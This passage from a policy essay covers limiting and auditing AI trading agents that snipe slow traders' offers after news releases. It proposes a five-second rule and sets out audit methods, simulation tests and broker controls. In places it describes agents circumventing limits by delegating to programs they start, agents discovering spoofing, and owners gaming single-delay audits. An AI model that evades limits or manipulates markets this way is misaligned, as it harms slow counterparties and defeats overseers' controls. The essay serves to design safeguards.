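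The hardest case to police is an agent that writes a fast program and leaves it running. If the limit applies only to the model, the model can comply while the program snipes Ruth in 300 milliseconds. OpenAI's 2025 edition required any sub-agents to work within the limits agreed with the user, and Mowshowitz reports that the new one prohibits models from getting around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. For trading, a limit on the account is simpler because it covers every order the account sends, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

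That would still not cover a customer who asks a model for a trading script and runs it from a different account. A developer could tell its models to refuse, but the request is ordinary programming work. Refusing would also hinder researchers and exchanges that need such scripts for testing, and people who want to snipe can find scripts elsewhere.

### Wording that covers most cases

A rule along these lines would cover most of the hard cases:

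> For five seconds after a listed public release about an asset, no order from the agent's account may accept a standing offer in that asset. The only exception is a sale of what the owner already holds, at a trigger price the owner set before the release. The rule never delays a cancellation.

The agent can still withdraw its own offers immediately, and stop-loss orders still work. Daniel can trade about as fast as anyone who trades by hand. A program started by the agent must also wait, because it uses the same account. The rule has no effect in markets where only a continuous price matters. It also doesn't delay an agent that spent an hour on polling data, unless a listed release comes out just before the agent wants to buy.

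Its weak point is the list of releases, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. A list can't include a rumour, a reporter's scoop or a goal that a fan sees from the stands, so the agent could still snipe after any of these. A broader rule against acting on *any* public information less than five seconds old would close this gap, but the developer would then have to prove what the agent had acted on. With a list, the developer needs only the times of the release and the order.

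The five-second figure is also a choice, based on Ruth's four seconds, which are invented. An exchange could replace the four seconds with a real figure by measuring how long people take to cancel after a release, since it can see which cancellations come through its app and which come from programs.

### Who would apply it

A broker that offers Claude in its own app could write the five-second rule into its instructions to Claude. Anthropic calls such a broker an operator, and operators may restrict Claude's default behavior and stop users from changing the restriction. Claude should generally follow such instructions if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for them. Code written in advance would still need its own check.

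When a customer instead connects their own Claude agent to the broker, the broker's messages reach Claude as results from an outside tool. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in such results as information, not commands, so a request from the broker to wait would have no authority over the agent. The broker would have to enforce the wait on its own servers by refusing orders that arrive too soon. That also works for agents built on other companies' models and for plain scripts that use the agent's account.

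OpenAI's 2025 edition suggests recording the limits on a long task in a standard form that the platform can check. The form has entries for the latest time the agent may act, the most it may spend and the tools it may use. It has no entry for the earliest time the agent may act, which a rule requiring a wait would need, but a broker or customer could put that rule in the entry for restrictions on tools.

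Anthropic could also write the rule itself. Besides the constitution, it gives Claude specific guidelines for tools and agents, some of which it may use in training without publishing widely. An unpublished rule making Claude wait would be hard to reconcile with loyalty to customers, who would bear its cost without knowing, or with the constitution, which says that Claude should make it clear when it holds back on a task and not pass off weaker work as its best. The constitution is written for Anthropic's general models, so a model built specially for a trading firm might not have to follow it.

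OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that one reason to publish is that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and this applies to Ruth too. If she knew that most agents on her exchange waited five seconds, she could decide whether leaving an offer up was worth the risk. But snipers would know too, and they could buy a stale offer in the first second and resell it to the agents that arrive four seconds later. Having each agent wait a random time between five and ten seconds would spread out the orders and make that resale harder to time, but snipers could still guess that buyers were coming.

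## How a limit could be audited

An auditor can check compliance with the five-second rule using little more than the times of the listed releases and of the account's orders. But an agent that complies, by waiting exactly five seconds or by trading on rumours that aren't on the list, may still earn most of its money by being early. To find out whether the rule achieves anything, the auditor has to measure where the agent's profit comes from and how much the people it trades with lose.

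### Replaying the trades late

A delayed replay recomputes an agent's past trades as if each order had arrived some seconds later. Write P(0) for the agent's actual profit and P(d) for its profit with a delay of d seconds. The speed-dependent share of its profit is then

1 − P(d) ÷ P(0).

The auditor needs the agent's log of orders and a recording of the order book. For each order, the auditor looks up the book as it stood d seconds after the order arrived and fills the order from the offers still within its price limit. If there were none, the auditor leaves out the trade and any later sale of the contracts the agent would have bought.

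In a replay with a five-second delay, the agent that sniped Ruth finds her offer cancelled and everyone else asking about $0.61, so it buys nothing and loses its $8 profit. The agent that bought from her after studying the polling data for an hour finds the offer still there and keeps its $8 profit. The replay distinguishes the two trades, which looked the same on Ruth's account statement.

Here is an invented month for an agent that made $1,000.

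| Delay | Profit in the replay | Speed-dependent share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 0% |
| 1 second | $620 | 38% |
| 10 seconds | $250 | 75% |
| 60 seconds | $180 | 82% |

The first ten seconds of delay cost this agent $750, and the next fifty cost it only $70. The remaining $180 is not necessarily a reward for analysis, because profit from reading something like the forty-page ruling could survive a minute's delay and still depend on speed. The auditor should therefore try longer delays too. Testing several delays also makes the audit harder to game, because owners who knew that the auditor tested only a five-second delay could concentrate on news that takes a person a minute to read.

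The replay should normally delay only the orders that accept offers, because delaying cancellations too would make an agent's defensive speed look like sniping. The auditor should report the difference in dollars as well as the percentage, which can be misleading when profits are small. For example, an agent that made $20 but would have lost $50 with a ten-second delay has a speed-dependent share of 350%.

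The main weakness of a replay is that there is no record of what would have happened if the agent had been slower. The agent actually took Ruth's offer after 0.3 seconds, so the replay has to put her 100 contracts back and guess how long they would have stayed. If nobody else was watching, they would have been there until she cancelled at four seconds, and the agent could still have bought them after a one-second delay, but if nine other agents were watching, the contracts would have gone almost at once.

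An auditor can calculate both extremes. If the $620 in the table assumes that a rival would have taken every such offer, and the agent would have made $900 had all the offers lasted the full second, then the speed-dependent share at one second is between 10% and 38%. This range doesn't account for how other traders responded to the agent. The agent's purchase may have prompted makers to raise their prices, so prices might have adjusted more slowly without it.

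An agent's recorded orders are better evidence for an audit than a new run of its model, because an auditor who reran an unstable model would be testing trades that it never made. Barton and colleagues gave several frontier models 416 situations captured from live trading. The quality of the decisions was about the same across models, but the stability of their choices differed sharply from one model family to another. Storing the orders is practical, since the same team's records cover 7.5 million calls to a model.

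### What the price did next

A month's profit is also a noisy measure. The agent that sniped Ruth gains $48 or loses $52, depending on how the contract settles. With swings that large, auditors would need about 150 similar trades to clearly distinguish an average gain of $8 from luck. They can avoid most of this noise by using the price shortly after each trade instead of the settlement.

If the agent buys Q contracts at price p, and the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell is m some time later, the seller has lost

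Q × (m − p).

For a sale by the agent, the sign is reversed. The next table applies this to 100 contracts bought from Ruth at $0.52.

| What the agent did | Her loss, using the price just before the trade | 5 seconds later | 1 hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought after an announcement | −$1 | $8 | $8 |
| Bought after research that others later confirm | −$1 | −$1 | $8 |
| Bought for no particular reason | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

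The minus signs mean Ruth is a dollar ahead, because she sold for a cent more than the midpoint. The loss from sniping appears within seconds and then stops growing, while the loss to a better analyst appears later. Unlike the replay, this test doesn't require guessing how a hypothetical market would have behaved.

It needs care in thin markets. In the order book from the first section, buying Ruth's 100 contracts leaves $0.56 as the best offer, which moves the midpoint from $0.51 to $0.53 even though there is no new information. The right interval also varies. Aquilina and colleagues measured race profits at eight intervals, from a millisecond to 100 seconds. The profits took about ten seconds to level off for the largest companies and about a minute for the next tier.

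The auditor then splits the results by type of counterparty, because an average can obscure large losses in one group. Suppose an agent makes 900 trades with firms, which lose 0.2 cents a contract, and 100 trades of the same size with people, who lose 4 cents. The average loss is 0.58 cents, which looks harmless. The auditor should also compare the people's losses with what they lost to other buyers in the same contracts. If they lost 4 cents to those buyers too, the agent is no worse than the rest of the market.

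### Finding the races

The price test shows that Ruth lost money, but not that anyone raced for her offer. Aquilina and colleagues define a race as a group of messages that meets four conditions:

- At least two traders act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- Either all of them try to take the offer, or some try to take it while others try to cancel.
- At least one succeeds and at least one fails.
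- They all act at the same time.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. The researchers therefore looked at whether the later trader could have been responding to the earlier message. Suppose the exchange takes 150 microseconds to reply to a message, about the median time. The fastest firms need another 29 microseconds to react to that reply. A second message that arrives within 179 microseconds of the first therefore can't be a response to it, so both traders must have been reacting to something earlier. The researchers capped this window at 500 microseconds, because in a longer one the second trader might have seen fresh news from another market.

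They timed the messages at the outer edge of the exchange's network, because a trader's own speed makes no difference once a message has passed that point. Inside the network, a message can be delayed slightly on its way to the matching computer, and in about 4% of races the winner's message had reached the edge after the first loser's.

The method depends on the failed messages, which ordinary order-book data leave out. Suppose a second agent also tried to buy Ruth's contracts.

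| Time after the announcement | Message | Exchange's reply | Does it appear in ordinary order-book data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3000 seconds | First agent buys 100 at $0.52 | Filled | Yes |
| 0.3001 seconds | Second agent tries to buy 100 at $0.52 | Nothing left | No |
| 4 seconds | Ruth tries to cancel | Too late | No |

The two failures left the order book unchanged, so they don't appear. For the London study, the Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get 2.2 billion messages from the exchange, including failures.

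Ruth's cancellation came far too late to count as part of a race, so the method needs adapting for people. A cancellation identifies the order it is meant to withdraw, so an exchange doesn't need a time window to match hers to the sale. It could count the sales whose owners tried to cancel within, say, ten seconds after a release. That count would be the most direct measure of how often people lose as Ruth did, but it would be too low because it would leave out anyone who was away from the screen or who saw the sale before trying to cancel.

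### Telling people from machines

Splitting losses by counterparty requires knowing which traders are people. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) notes that public datasets don't label types of trader, but some futures exchanges collect a label with each order. CME Group requires traders to mark every order accurately as manual or automated, according to its *Point of Order Origination*.

These labels don't quite fit the purpose, though. ICE, another futures exchange, tells firms in its *IFUS Tag 1028 FAQ* to mark an order as automated if a person enters it but the firm's software controls when it goes to the exchange. An auditor could therefore mistake a slow person using such software for a bot. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) also defines automation broadly. Under its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), written for national regulators,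 an order still counts as algorithmic if a program set its terms and a person then approved it. That would include orders from agents that ask their owners before each trade.

In crypto markets, researchers have to infer which traders are people. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) counts trades made through the website of the token exchange Pump.fun as human trades, and direct calls to the exchange's code as bot trades. This rule would count an agent that operates a web browser as a person.

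On Polymarket, researchers see only wallets. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 2.48 million of them and warns that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* sorts 243,155 wallets by behaviour into 821 manipulators, 227 market makers and 242,107 "retail/other". This classification works for studying manipulators, but the last group contains every wallet that fit neither of the other groups, probably including many sniping programs.

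An auditor may not need to identify which traders are people. The limit is meant to protect traders who react slowly, and an exchange could sort accounts by how long they have taken to cancel orders after past releases. Ruth would count as slow, and so would a person with an agent that is slow to cancel.

The auditor should also avoid sampling trades at random. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found that the top 1% of maker addresses accounted for 84% of maker volume. Small makers like Ruth therefore supplied at most about a sixth of it, so a random sample weighted by money would consist mostly of an agent's trades with professionals.

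### Bad data on Polymarket

The price test also depends on knowing which side started each trade. If the auditor wrongly thinks Ruth accepted the agent's offer, her loss is recorded as the agent's. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, compared the trade directions inferred from Polymarket's public order-book feed with the permanent record on the blockchain. They agreed only about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The usual method of inferring direction is right about 80% of the time for US shares.

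The feed shows which side of the book changed but not who caused the change. If Ruth's 100 contracts disappear, she may have sold them or cancelled her order. If the inferred trade direction were right 59% of the time and the errors were random, every measured loss would shrink to 2 × 0.59 − 1 = 18% of its true size, so Ruth's $8 would look like $1.44. The errors in Dubach's data were worse. In one week, the measured cost of trading changed sign in two-thirds of the markets he could compare. A separate message in the feed reports the last trade and may do better, but Dubach didn't test it.

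Guessing from price changes whether a Polymarket trade was a purchase or a sale doesn't work. Qin and Yang tested two standard rules and found them right 49.83% and 50.51% of the time. One common rule treats a trade as a purchase if the price has just risen, and repeats its last guess if the price hasn't changed. Long runs of trades happen at the same round price, so the rule keeps repeating an old guess.

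The blockchain record solves this problem because it shows which side paid in dollars and which in contracts. But it lists many trades twice, once for each side, and removing the duplicates cuts Qin and Yang's total volume from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion. On some rows, the wallet in the field labelled "maker" belongs to the trader who started the trade, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026). An auditor who took the label literally would record Ruth as the sniper. Polymarket also replaced its exchange software in April 2026, so tools written for the older records may need changing.

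Timing is a harder problem for a five-second rule. The blockchain names the traders, but it adds a block of transactions only about every two seconds, and Dubach's estimated times were off by up to four seconds. The public feed has precise times but no names. An outsider could use the blockchain to measure what an agent's counterparties had lost an hour later, but would need Polymarket's own records to prove that the agent waited five seconds.

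### A test before release

A developer or broker could test an agent before any customer uses it. Old market data are a poor test for a language model, because its training may have included what happened next. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes research in which trading strategies based on such models did extraordinarily well on historical data, but the best of them lost at least half their performance on events after the models' training ended. The test should therefore use invented news in a simulated market.

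Testers could use ABIDES, the simulator used in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020). ABIDES models how long messages take to travel and how long traders take to compute. These times matter because, as *Time Matters* (2021) found, results in simulated markets depend on how quickly traders react relative to each other. Testers could also adapt the real-time simulator that Cheng and colleagues built for language-model agents.

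The testers would add slow participants to the simulated market. Some would post offers and try to cancel them a few seconds after each piece of news, and others would post offers and walk away. The testers would give the agent an ordinary instruction such as "trade the news", then try harder tests, such as telling it that everyone on the exchange is a professional. They would check that it never accepts an offer too early, and that it still cancels its own offers at once and carries out stop-loss orders. They could then rerun the market with the agent's orders delayed. Unlike in a replay of real trades, the other traders would respond to the delay, but only in the ways the testers had programmed.

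The test should look for other behaviour besides sniping, such as spoofing. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, discusses hypothetical agents that learn to trade corporate bonds by trial and error. According to the review, it is conceptually possible that such an agent could discover spoofing for itself, as Wellman fears.

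An agent that passes the test could still commit many breaches once it is widely used. If it obeys the rule after all 300 simulated releases, the testers can be 95% confident only that it breaks the rule less than about 1% of the time. If 150,000 accounts each met twenty releases a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 30,000 breaches a month. The test can therefore find bad agents, but another safeguard has to stop the remaining breaches.

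### Checks after release

FMSB puts more weight on monitoring what a complex model does than on explaining why it made a decision. It recommends controls outside the AI system that check every order before it reaches the market, controls that detect problems afterwards, and a named person accountable for each system. At a minimum, a model should give the same output under equivalent conditions, which could be difficult for agents whose choices vary from run to run.

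This advice suits a limit on speed, because a broker's server can refuse an early order regardless of why the agent sent it. But the review reflects discussions with FMSB's own members, who have an interest in its conclusion that AI needs no separate rules. It also says that, as of February 2026, firms weren't known to use generative AI to trade directly. About three months later, Robinhood let customers connect their agents.

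The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers testing environments and controlled deployment for trading algorithms. ESMA's non-binding guidance adds that firms should consider testing again after retraining a model, replacing an outside supplier or entering new markets, and should watch for small changes that add up. A broker that switched its customers to a new version of Claude would have good reason to repeat the whole test.

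Firms must also have what ESMA calls hard blocks, which stop orders that exceed limits on price or size. Traders can't override them, even by splitting an order into smaller pieces. The same controls could enforce a five-second wait, although the current rules don't require it. The firm remains responsible even when someone else supplies the algorithm, so a broker covered by these rules couldn't blame the model's developer.

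The checks need different records, which limits who can carry them out.

| Check | Records needed | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting after a release | Times of releases and orders | Broker or exchange |
| Delayed replay | The agent's orders and the recorded order book | Broker, or an outside auditor with the owner's consent |
| Price movement by counterparty | Both sides of each trade | Exchange or regulator; on Polymarket, partly anyone |
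| Races and late cancellations | Every message, including failures | Exchange, or a regulator that demands the data |
| Simulated market | The agent itself | Developer, broker or independent laboratory |

A developer whose model runs on customers' own software may never learn whether an order succeeded, so it would depend on brokers for almost all information after release. Exchanges hold the best records, but those that sell fast connections have little reason to publish how much slow customers lose. Prediction markets could be easier to audit, because Polymarket's trades are public. If developers or brokers disclosed which wallets their agents use, outside researchers could measure what those agents' counterparties lose without needing permission or a regulator's demand for records.
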